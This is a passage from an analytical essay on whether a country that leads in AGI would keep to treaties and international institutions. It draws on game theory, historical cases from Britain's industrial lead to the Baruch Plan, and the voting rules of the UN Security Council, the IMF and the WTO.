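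The leader might not need the others' cooperation. States made rules for dividing up the radio spectrum because no country could settle the matter alone. But no such rules emerged where power was lopsided and governments disagreed about principles, as with satellite observation of the Earth, where a country that could photograph its neighbours from orbit didn't need their permission.

AI could fall on either side of this line. Companies need common standards if AI agents from different countries are to make payments or sign contracts with one another, and a leader would probably want to write those standards. A leader whose systems could adapt to every foreign standard would have less need to agree on one.

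### Why a leader might bind itself

A very strong state sometimes accepts limits that nobody could impose on it. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies states that have just won a major war and gained what he calls a "windfall" of power. Such a state can dominate the others, abandon them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. To build an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, which it does by joining institutions that restrict its own use of power. In return, the weaker states commit to rules that favour it.

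Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make this exchange easier, because the winner is better able to give up short-term gains for long-term ones and the weaker states have more to fear if it stays unbound. The repeated game suggests nearly the opposite, since a better outside option makes the leader harder to hold to an agreement. Both can be true, because the game describes whether the leader needs an existing agreement, while Ikenberry describes what it could gain from a new one.

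The leader's reason for binding itself to rules depends heavily on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose an unbound leader gets a benefit of 4 a year while it leads and 1 a year after someone overtakes it. If it binds itself, it gets 3 a year permanently, because the others keep following its rules after it declines. It values each year at 90 percent of the one before. If it is sure of leading forever, staying unbound is worth 40 and binding itself is worth 30. The two choices are equal when the chance of losing the lead is about 5.6 percent a year, which means an expected lead of 18 years. A leader that expects a shorter lead does better by binding itself.

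A leader would have little reason to accept limits if its economic advantage were decisive, but good reason if it expected followers to catch up within a decade. Followers that want a restrained leader therefore have to persuade it that its lead will be temporary, and they may not know whether that is true.

The calculation also assumes that the followers will keep the rules once they are strong. If they keep them only in part, so that the former leader gets 2 a year instead of 3, the leader gains from binding itself only if it expects to lead for less than nine years. The followers therefore have the same commitment problem as the leader.

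An AGI leader would also differ from the winner of a war. War usually destroys the old order and exhausts the winner's rivals, so the winner negotiates at or near the height of its relative power. After an AGI breakthrough, the old institutions would still exist and some of the followers would have nuclear weapons. The leader's power would also still be growing, so it might get better terms by waiting a year. It would then have a strong reason to delay a settlement, unless it thought its lead was about to peak.

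Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more credible commitments than other states. Keohane gives a related reason when he argues that outsiders can see how an open government makes decisions and judge whether it is serious. An American government that ran AGI development as a secret military project would lose part of this advantage. If China led instead, it would start with less of this advantage, so other countries might want inspections or payment before they trusted its restraint.

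Critics doubt that the United States ever bound itself very tightly. According to a Cato Institute paper, it stretched or broke liberal rules while building the postwar order and often relied on coercion. Ikenberry himself acknowledges that Washington tried to tie others down while leaving itself as free as possible. His theory requires only enough restraint to make other states feel safer inside the order than outside it. But if the United States would accept only that much restraint when it expected rivals to recover, an AGI leader that didn't expect rivals to catch up might accept less.

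The years after the Cold War offer some evidence on this dispute. Mearsheimer wrote in 1994 that NATO, having lost its Soviet enemy, would have to disappear or reorganise itself around the new balance of power. Ikenberry argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that such alliances kept their influence because they bind their members together. NATO survived, which fits Ikenberry's account better. A realist could reply that the United States remained by far the strongest member and still found the alliance useful.

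### Pressure from inside the leading country

All of these arguments treat the leading state as a single calculating government. But its courts, voters, companies and ministries may want it to keep a treaty that the president or party leadership would like to break, and they may be the only ones left with any power over what the state does.

Some commitments would cost too little to be worth breaking. Suppose a leader with an output of 100 promises to pay 1 a year towards inspections or aid. After ten years of 28 percent annual growth, the payment is less than a tenth of a percent of its output. In the repeated game, T is barely above R because breaking such a commitment saves so little. If T is 3.1, R is 3 and P is 2.8, the threshold is only 0.33, even though the leader's outside option is nearly as good as cooperating. A rich state might well keep paying for decades to avoid a dispute.

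Limits on AI itself would cost the leader far more. If a safety agreement reduced its growth from 28 percent a year to 26, its output would be about 15 percent lower after ten years. There is good reason to expect a leader to keep paying for aid and inspectors, because they cost it little, but that reason gives little support for expecting it to obey the restrictions followers care about most.

Divided interests within a state might help keep it in a treaty. Exporters want foreign markets and fear retaliation, and AI companies want customers abroad. Ministries that have worked with foreign officials for years may defend the agreements they manage. A government planning to leave a treaty could face opposition from many of its own businesses and officials. But companies that lost business because of the treaty would lobby against it, as would-be seabed miners have done in the United States.

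AGI could weaken these pressures just when they were most needed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) notes that elites have historically depended on the population for production and military strength. If AI and robots replaced workers, researchers and soldiers, elites would have less reason to respect democratic institutions, and voters who wanted to keep a treaty might be unable to make their government do so. Carvalho also suggests that AI companies could absorb much of the economy and then become part of the security state, which would leave fewer independent businesses to lobby for foreign trade.

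He presents this as a low-probability catastrophe, so it doesn't show that domestic opposition would fail. Courts and elections could well survive the first years of AGI. But opposition would be a weak safeguard in the most dangerous case, where a small group had used AGI to take control of the leading country. It also matters less in a country whose courts and voters already had little influence.

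Legitimacy, meaning that others accept the leader's position as rightful, is harder to weigh. A leader whose rules seem fair needs fewer threats to enforce them, which saves money and trouble. AI could reduce that saving by making surveillance and policing cheaper. Legitimacy would remain valuable wherever force was useless or too risky, such as in persuading foreign companies to invest or dealing with nuclear-armed states.

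### How long a treaty takes

Even a leader willing to accept limits might outgrow them before they took effect. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, estimates that creating and ratifying an AGI treaty, and setting up a system to govern AGI, may take ten, twenty or more years. This is one author's judgement, not a measurement of past treaties, and simpler agreements can move faster. The table gives the size of the leader's economy when a treaty takes effect, compared with its size when talks began:

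| Leader's doubling time | Two years of talks | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 years | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 2.8 years (28% growth) | 1.6 times | 12 times | 139 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 1,024 times | About a million times |

Binder estimates a doubling time of four years for electricity at first, and one year for an economy that already has the right machines. Growth might hit a physical limit long before it reached the largest figures. But even an economy that doubled every four years would grow more than fivefold during a ten-year negotiation, so the treaty would be out of date by the time it was finished.

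The delay would also favor the leader in bargaining. In the earlier illustration, a leader and a follower that began a ten-year negotiation as equals would be far from equal when it ended. The leader could get better terms by prolonging the talks, so the follower would do better to accept an imperfect agreement early than to hold out for a good one.

Negotiators could keep a treaty from becoming outdated as quickly by writing formulas into it. A payment set at 0.1 percent of the leader's output would grow with its economy, while a fixed sum would shrink as a share of output. A rule could likewise limit a country's computing power to a multiple of what others have, instead of a fixed number of chips. But such formulas would also make the treaty more burdensome for a growing leader and give it a stronger reason to leave.

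Extending an existing institution may be quicker than founding a new one. Keohane argues that once members have agreed on principles and set up a forum, each new subject is easier to negotiate. A crisis can also speed up the creation of an institution, as the oil shock of the 1970s did for the International Energy Agency. A serious AI accident might have the same effect, but governments could not count on one happening in time.

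AI could draft and translate treaties in minutes, but legislatures would still have to approve them. Glenn imagines an AGI that helps a United Nations agency update its rules, and he wants continuous audits of AGI systems because they could keep rewriting their own code. Automated inspectors might catch violations within days, which would help hold the leading state to an agreement even if it could do well outside it. But other states would have to trust the inspection system, and the leading state would probably be the one best able to build it.

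## What earlier dominant powers did with treaties and institutions

Keohane and Ikenberry expect a dominant state to keep many agreements out of self-interest, while Mearsheimer expects it to keep only those it would have followed anyway. Three historical cases provide a rough test of these predictions: Britain after it industrialised, the United States after 1945, and the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In each case, the dominant state mostly kept agreements with states that could hurt or help it, and complied less strictly with its agreements with other states.

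### Britain's lead and the treaties it forced on China

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing output, in percent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

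Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactures in each of these years. Its lead over China was much larger per person. On an index by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Macmillan reproduces, Britain had 16 times as much industry per head as China in 1860 and 33 times as much in 1900. But China had far more people, and the economist Angus Maddison estimated that its whole economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and still nearly twice the size in 1870.

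Between those dates Britain defeated China in two wars, the second alongside France. British steamships could fight their way up Chinese rivers, and in 1842 British forces cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China's larger output didn't help, because little of it went into weapons that could stop a steam-powered fleet. So a leader with a military advantage that the other side can't counter may not need a larger economy to impose a treaty.

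The Treaty of Nanking (1842) gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. A supplementary treaty the next year put British subjects in China under British law and promised Britain any privilege that China later gave another country. China also had to hold its tariffs at around 5 percent. In the 1850s Britain wanted better terms, and it gained more ports and legal opium imports through the Second Opium War.

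These treaties suited Britain better than conquest would have, because it got the trade without governing the country. They also lasted long after Britain had lost its lead. China regained control of its tariffs only around 1930, and Britain gave up its legal privileges in 1943. Other powers had obtained the same privileges by then, so China had to bargain with all of them. An imposed agreement can therefore outlast the gap in power that produced it, especially if several countries benefit from it.

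### The agreements Britain kept

Britain was much more careful with European states and the United States. It had the strongest navy, and from 1889 it aimed to match the next two navies combined, but its army was too small to fight France or Prussia on land without allies.

In 1839 Britain and the other main European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each of them, promising to fight whichever one invaded Belgium, and neither did. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain declared war. Britain might well have fought without the 1839 guarantee, because it had long wanted to keep any strong rival away from the Belgian coast, but the guarantee probably made it easier to persuade Parliament and the public.

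In the Declaration of Paris (1856), Britain limited its strongest weapon by agreeing not to seize enemy goods from neutral ships unless they were war supplies. In return, the other signatories gave up privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to raid enemy trade. This was a good bargain for Britain, which had the most merchant ships to lose. But in 1915, in a war it feared losing, Britain announced that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany, including those on neutral ships.

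Two nineteenth-century disputes at sea show how much Britain's conduct depended on the other country's power. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built raiders for the Confederacy that sank Union merchant ships. Britain agreed to arbitration, lost in 1872, and paid the United States $15.5 million. It agreed partly because the United States could have threatened Canada, and partly because it wanted a rule against neutral countries supplying raiders that might someday attack its own ships. In its dispute with Brazil over the slave trade, Britain had the better moral case, but it also knew that Brazil couldn't retaliate. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to do it. Brazil banned the slave trade that year.

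Britain tried to keep its technology at home by prohibiting skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. Neither law worked very well, since workers left anyway and took the designs with them. German industry caught up. Britain mined 15 times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s but only one and a half times as much in the early 1900s, according to figures that Fordham University reproduces. By 1913 Germany accounted for 17.7 percent of world industrial production and Britain for 14 percent.

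How long Britain led depends on the measure. Revised Maddison Project figures, discussed in Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, suggest that Britain and the United States had about the same income per head until around 1870, when the United States pulled away. If so, Britain led the United States in manufacturing for most of the nineteenth century without ever being much richer per head.

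### How the United States wrote the rules after 1945

Maddison estimated that the United States produced about 27 percent of world output in 1950. Its share was higher in 1945, when much of Europe and Japan was in ruins, but the commonly cited figure of one half usually refers to manufacturing. In 1950 the American economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet one.

The United States used this position to found institutions that couldn't easily act against it. It had a veto on the United Nations Security Council, as did the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which 44 countries planned at Bretton Woods in 1944, gave members votes mostly in proportion to their financial contributions. Changing the Fund's basic rules took four-fifths of the votes, so the United States, which started with roughly 30 percent, could block any such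 change alone.

This is the kind of bargain Ikenberry describes, though the limits on the United States were loose. Weaker members got loans and a say, and the United States got rules it liked. It stayed out when it didn't like the result. American officials did much to design the International Trade Organization, for example, but Congress never approved it, and a less formal trade agreement took its place.

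The United States was also hard on its closest ally. As a condition of a $3.75 billion loan in 1946, it made Britain promise to let foreigners exchange pounds freely for dollars within about a year. Britain did so in July 1947 and lost dollars so fast that it had to stop after five weeks. Britain had also moved its atomic experts into the American bomb project, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the two countries would keep working together after the war. But in August 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the promise, prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any country. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. It had no way to enforce the agreement once the American bomb worked, and allies that pool their AI research with a leading country might face the same problem.

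In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, the most important Bretton Woods promise it broke. By then its lead had shrunk and foreigners held more dollars than its gold could cover. So a state may leave an agreement because it has become too weak to keep it, not only because it is strong enough not to need it.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered, at least on paper, to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb, because the planners doubted that inspections alone would work. They wanted to spread the plants across several countries so that no state would have all of them if the scheme collapsed.

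Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, made it tougher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his changes, which included leaving most mining and refining to private companies and removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal:

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
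|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet nuclear resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the Authority can ensure that nobody else is able to build one | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checks | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects others | Measures to enforce the ban come after it |
| Punishment | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

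Each plan required the other side to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and Washington could abandon the process halfway and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The U.S. army was also shrinking quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, so Washington was unwilling to give up the bomb without reliable controls.

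Neither side changed its position much, though in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to look reasonable in the meantime. By mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nothing came of them because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

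Baruch's dispute over the veto probably made little difference. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have punished it only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own. It is therefore hard to tell whether a fairer order of steps would have saved it, and there is a risk of reading too much into its failure.

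### What the nuclear monopoly was worth

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it won surprisingly few concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to help him in negotiations, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he accepted a more cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that it didn't. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly.

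In his book, summarised in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway says that Stalin expected atomic threats and, to show that he would not give in to them, took a harder line on Berlin and Eastern Europe than he might have otherwise. Holloway thinks the bomb helped to break up the wartime alliance sooner than Stalin had intended. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko similarly find that Hiroshima at first hardened Stalin's policy, according to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

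The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounded. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin knew this from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project who was spying for him. The US government never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. A bolder government with hundreds of bombs might have won more concessions or started a war.

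The bomb may still have discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to. Deterring an attack is easier than forcing a state to give up territory it already holds, because a state that holds the territory can stay put and wait to see whether the threat is real.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American choices about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation as depending on how long Washington expected its atomic monopoly to last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and they wanted an international agreement. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. This fits the argument that a leader has more reason to bind itself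 if it expects to be overtaken soon. Bush and Conant were right about the timing. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which still surprised most American planners.

The Soviet Union might have caught up sooner if it had trusted its spies. They reported on the American project for years, but Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make Moscow waste money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the Soviet project's scientific director to ask for whatever he liked, and in 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so the stolen secrets saved it perhaps two or three years. Demonstrating the weapon may have done more to end the American monopoly than the theft did, because it showed a sceptical government that the effort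 would be worthwhile.

### Acting with and without the UN after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, the United States had no military equal. In 2003 it accounted for more than 40 percent of the world's military spending. Its economy was roughly eight times the size of China's in 2000, according to DataHub's *How the world economy reshuffled between 2000 and 2023*, though the ratio was much smaller after adjusting for China's lower prices.

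The United States had the UN's approval for its war against Iraq in early 1991, some months before the Soviet Union broke up. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council voted twelve to two in November 1990 to authorise force, with China abstaining. The United States worked hard for those votes, and it cut most of its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted no. Approval helped it share the burden, and other countries paid about $54 billion of the war's cost of roughly $61 billion.

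In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. It didn't ask the Security Council to authorize the bombing, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. But in June the NATO governments went back to the Council for a resolution that put Kosovo under UN administration. They needed the UN for the postwar settlement, partly because Russia would accept a UN administration but not a NATO one.

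The United States and Britain tried to get a UN Security Council resolution before invading Iraq in 2003. They gave up when they couldn't get the votes and invaded anyway. No country imposed sanctions on them. The clearest immediate setback came from Turkey, whose parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, despite an offer of billions of dollars in aid. The United States had to drop its plan for a large invasion from the north.

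The United States also paid most of the cost of the Iraq war, more than $800 billion over the following decade. Comparing this with the 1991 figure exaggerates the value of UN approval. The 1991 war ended after six weeks, while the occupation of Iraq lasted more than eight years and would have been expensive even with UN approval. Other governments also had their own reasons to pay for the defence of Kuwait. The comparison still suggests that a leader acting without approval should expect less help, though this matters less if the leader is rich enough not to need it.

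In these years the United States also stayed out of several new treaties. It didn't join the ban on landmines or the International Criminal Court, and it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests, although the United States had not tested a weapon since 1992. In 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. Russia could do little about it at the time. The next day it declared itself free of another arms treaty, and over time it developed weapons meant to get past American defences.

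The United States was more constrained in trade. In 2002 President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, nine months after he had invaded Iraq without Security Council authorization. The EU's threat was credible because its economy was nearly as large as America's, but nobody could threaten anything comparable over Iraq.

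China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American support, and by 2023 the American economy was less than twice the size of China's. Trade was only one of the reasons China caught up, but the United States was helping to run an institution that contributed to it. A government that believed its lead in AGI was decisive might not give a potential rival the same help.

### How far these cases apply to AGI

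No gap in income per person in these cases came close to Sytsma's hundredfold benchmark. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, find that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. The closest thing to an exception is in manufacturing, where Britain had 100 times as much industry per head as India in 1900, on Bairoch's index. Britain already ruled India by then, so the two could not make a treaty as equals. But the gap didn't cause the conquest, which began in the 1750s, when the two countries had nearly the same amount of industry per head.

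The historical leads also grew far more slowly. Between 1750 and 1880, Britain's manufacturing grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, while Sytsma's benchmark requires 26. Belgium, Brazil and China had decades to learn what Britain would and would not do, but countries behind an AGI leader might have only a few years to learn the same about it.

Each lead over the main rivals eroded, largely because technology spread. Britain lost its position to the United States and Germany, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, and China's economy grew. But many other countries did not catch up for a very long time. The OECD's *The World Economy* puts incomes in Western Europe, North America, Australasia and Japan at twice those in the rest of the world in 1820 and seven times in 1998. States with their own engineers, money and government benefited most from the spread of technology.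 China under the treaties couldn't protect new industries with tariffs, though historians disagree about how much that held it back. The historical record is therefore less comforting for poorer countries that trail in AI than for China or Europe today.

Zaidi and Dafoe give further reasons for caution about the nuclear comparison. Private companies develop most AI, and more AI research is public than nuclear research was. Once a state can survive an attack and retaliate, more bombs add little, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious limit. They also warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, and one large shock could have changed the result.

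Adding two more cases helps less than it seems to, because two of the three involve the same country, and Britain and the United States both had elected legislatures, large private firms and a strong interest in foreign trade. Other dominant powers have behaved differently. In November 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the military alliance the Soviet Union had set up the year before, and within days Soviet troops had overthrown its government.

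## Existing institutions one by one, from the Security Council to the new AI bodies

The United States has been leaving international organisations without an AGI breakthrough. President Trump has withdrawn it from 66 of them in his second term, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN Population Fund, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*. He has also cut US funding to the UN and threatened to leave NATO. In January 2026 the country left the World Health Organization and, for the second time, the Paris climate agreement. Its share of world output stayed at about a quarter throughout, so if a country that leads in AGI abandons a treaty, its new wealth may not be the reason.

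The administration has been selective about which institutions it leaves. It kept its seats on the Security Council and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and GZERO Media concludes that it opposes institutions it can't influence or whose priorities conflict with its own. That is close to what Mearsheimer would predict. But a change of government can also reverse a withdrawal. The United States first left the Paris agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, which was easy because the other members had kept it going. An AGI leader might find returning less attractive. If its economy grew at 28 percent a year and everyone else's at 3, then after four years away it would be 2.4 times as large relative to the others as when it left.

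How much each institution would matter depends on how far ahead the leader is. With 40 percent of world output, the leader's economy would be two-thirds the size of all others combined. Sytsma's average growth gap would take the United States to about that share in 20 years. With 90 percent, the leader's economy would be nine times the size of the rest. Reaching that share would take nearly 90 years at Sytsma's average gap, or 15 years if the leader grew 28 percent a year and everyone else grew 3 percent.

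### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can authorise war and order all 193 UN members to impose sanctions. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council has no army, so it relies on members to supply troops and enforce its sanctions.

The Security Council veto already protects the United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AGI, and a larger economy would not add to that legal protection. The United States vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza in June and September 2025, though all 14 other members voted for them. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without the Council's approval, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution against the operation.

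The United States still went to the Council when it wanted help. In November 2025 the Council voted 13 to none to approve Trump's plan for Gaza, which included an international force. Several governments that might send troops wanted a UN mandate first. A leading country with 40 percent of world output would probably still want other countries' soldiers and money for such operations. With 90 percent, it could easily pay for the operations itself, and if it also had machines to do the soldiers' work, it would have much less use for a mandate.

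The Council can still affect other states when its permanent members disagree. Under an unusual rule attached to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not veto their return because it required no new vote, but both then refused to recognise the sanctions. The Europeans considered the sanctions legally in force, but their effect is weak because two large trading partners ignore them.

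But if a country without a veto led in AGI, such as Japan, Germany or India, nine Security Council votes could put it under sanctions. If it produced 40 percent of world output, sanctions could cut it off from an outside economy one and a half times its own size. If it produced 90 percent, the outside economy would be only a ninth of its size, so sanctions would hurt mainly if they cut off something it couldn't make.

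Such a leader could ask for a permanent seat, but that would require amending the UN Charter, which two-thirds of the members must ratify, including all five permanent ones. A rival with a permanent seat could therefore block it. The leader could more easily offer one permanent member enough AI or money to veto sanctions on its behalf. The Council might therefore restrain a leader without a veto for a while, particularly if the permanent members were united against it, which they rarely are.

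The UN also needs money from its strongest member, though not much. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, and no country has to pay more than 22 percent of it, however large its economy. The American share is about $760 million, less than 0.003 percent of American output. Yet the United States is the largest debtor, and in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the organisation risked financial collapse. Because the sum is so small, the leading country's willingness to pay will depend on politics, and other countries could replace its contribution.

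### Votes at the IMF

The IMF lends to governments that can't pay their foreign bills, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. It also reviews members' economies. In the year to April 2026 it lent $40 billion to 18 countries and completed 138 reviews, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

Each member has a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can borrow and most of its voting power. To judge whether quotas match countries' economic weight, the IMF uses a formula set out in its *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008):

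Calculated share = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

Y is the country's share of world output, with 60 percent weight on output at market exchange rates and 40 percent on output adjusted for price differences. O is its share of international payments and receipts. V measures how much its receipts and capital flows vary, as a share of the total for all countries, and R is its share of official reserves. The exponent shrinks large shares relative to small ones, and the IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The formula was still current in April 2026, when the IMF (2026) published its Diriyah Guiding Principles on quota reform, though members have agreed to work on a replacement.

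Output counts for half, so a leader with 70 percent of world output would draw 35 points from it before the exponent. If its share were 70 percent at market rates but only 50 percent after adjusting for prices, it would draw 31. The table assumes that the two shares are equal, that the leader has 12 percent of each of the other three measures, and that 20 countries of equal size divide up the rest:

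| Leader's share of world output | Points from output | All points, before the exponent | Calculated quota share | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 | 18.5 | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| 40% | 20 | 26 | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| 70% | 35 | 41 | 37.9% | 35.8% |
| 90% | 45 | 51 | 47.2% | 44.6% |

The leader's share of votes would be smaller than its quota share because the IMF divides 5.502 percent of all votes equally among its members. Even with 90 percent of the world's output, the leader wouldn't have a majority. It could get one if it also traded heavily, since openness can add up to 15 points. No country can have more than half of world trade, because every export is another country's import. A self-sufficient leader would get almost nothing from openness.

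A leader with 44.6 percent of the votes would still dominate. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it would lose only if countries with about nine-tenths of the remaining votes opposed it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Leech's finding that the United States' power at the IMF is already much greater than its share of the votes.

### Why the votes might not follow output

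The IMF's quota formula only guides negotiations. Changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block any change alone. Other members can also block an increase for the United States. No member's quota can be reduced without its consent.

This matters most if China leads. China has about 6 percent of IMF votes. If it produced 40 percent of world output, the formula would entitle it to almost four times as many, but the United States could block the increase. The Diriyah principles also call for avoiding "excessive change" in any member's quota share in a single review, and reviews may be five years apart. China would then have the world's largest economy but less formal power at the IMF than the United States, and it might well fund its own lender instead.

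Even changes that keep members' relative positions the same take years. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in all quotas, which would raise its permanent resources to $960 billion (Tran 2024, *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*). The increase was supposed to take effect in November 2024, but in October 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). If the leading economy grew 28 percent a year while the others grew 3 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 40 percent in a little over three years, about as long as the quota increase has been pending.

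In September, finance ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies again asked for a stronger voice, as Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports. They argue that their growing share of world output justifies it. The same argument would favour an AGI leader, and Bessent holds that any future change should reflect members' relative weight in the world economy.

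### Influence without more votes

The United States has recently changed what the IMF does without changing its own voting share. In 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of spending too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. The IMF has since merged its climate and gender units into a larger department and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post, GZERO Media reports. A year after his complaint, Bessent said the two sides were "very aligned". The Bretton Woods Project (2026), an organisation that monitors the IMF and World Bank, noted that the chair's statement from the April 2026 meeting of the IMF's main ministerial committee no longer defended multilateralism or mentioned the harm from protectionism.

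This is evidence that a dominant member can keep an institution alive while reducing its independence. It isn't conclusive, because the IMF's management may agree with some of the changes, and the new chief economist had criticised Trump's tariffs. But if the IMF avoids annoying its largest member when that member produces 25 percent of world output, it would probably not become bolder if the share rose to 40 percent.

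The World Bank, which lends for development, is in a similar position. The United States has an effective veto there too, according to *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the Bank to finance mining and mineral processing outside China, and the Bank plans to phase out its lending to China. An AGI leader short of refined minerals would find such a bank useful, at least until it had other suppliers.

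The leader could afford to replace both institutions. The IMF's planned $960 billion equals about 3 percent of American output today and would equal less than 0.3 percent after ten years of 28 percent annual growth. The United States already lends directly when it wants to. In 2025, the IMF agreed to lend Argentina $20 billion at Washington's urging, and the United States offered another $20 billion itself.

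A rich country still has reasons to lend through the IMF, which spreads losses among many members and takes the blame for unpopular loan conditions. If the leading country produced 40 percent of world output, it would also want to prevent financial crises among its customers. If it produced 90 percent, a crisis elsewhere would cost it little, and the IMF would be mainly a cheap way to influence other countries.

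Poorer countries would need the IMF more. In April, the G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, called a well-funded IMF "more important than ever". If the United States left, the remaining members would still have more than four-fifths of the quotas. They could keep lending to each other, though they would have to agree on who was in charge. Under the IMF's rules, its headquarters would move to the remaining member with the largest quota.

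### What the WTO offers a leader that trades less

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit their tariffs and to treat one another's goods equally, with exceptions such as free-trade areas. A panel hears complaints. The WTO can't fine anyone, but if the losing side neither complies nor agrees on compensation, the winner may retaliate with tariffs of its own.

The final stage of this process, an appeal to the Appellate Body, has not worked since December 2019. The United States has blocked appointments to the body since 2017, arguing among other things that its judges exceeded their powers, and no judges remain. A government that loses a case can therefore prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

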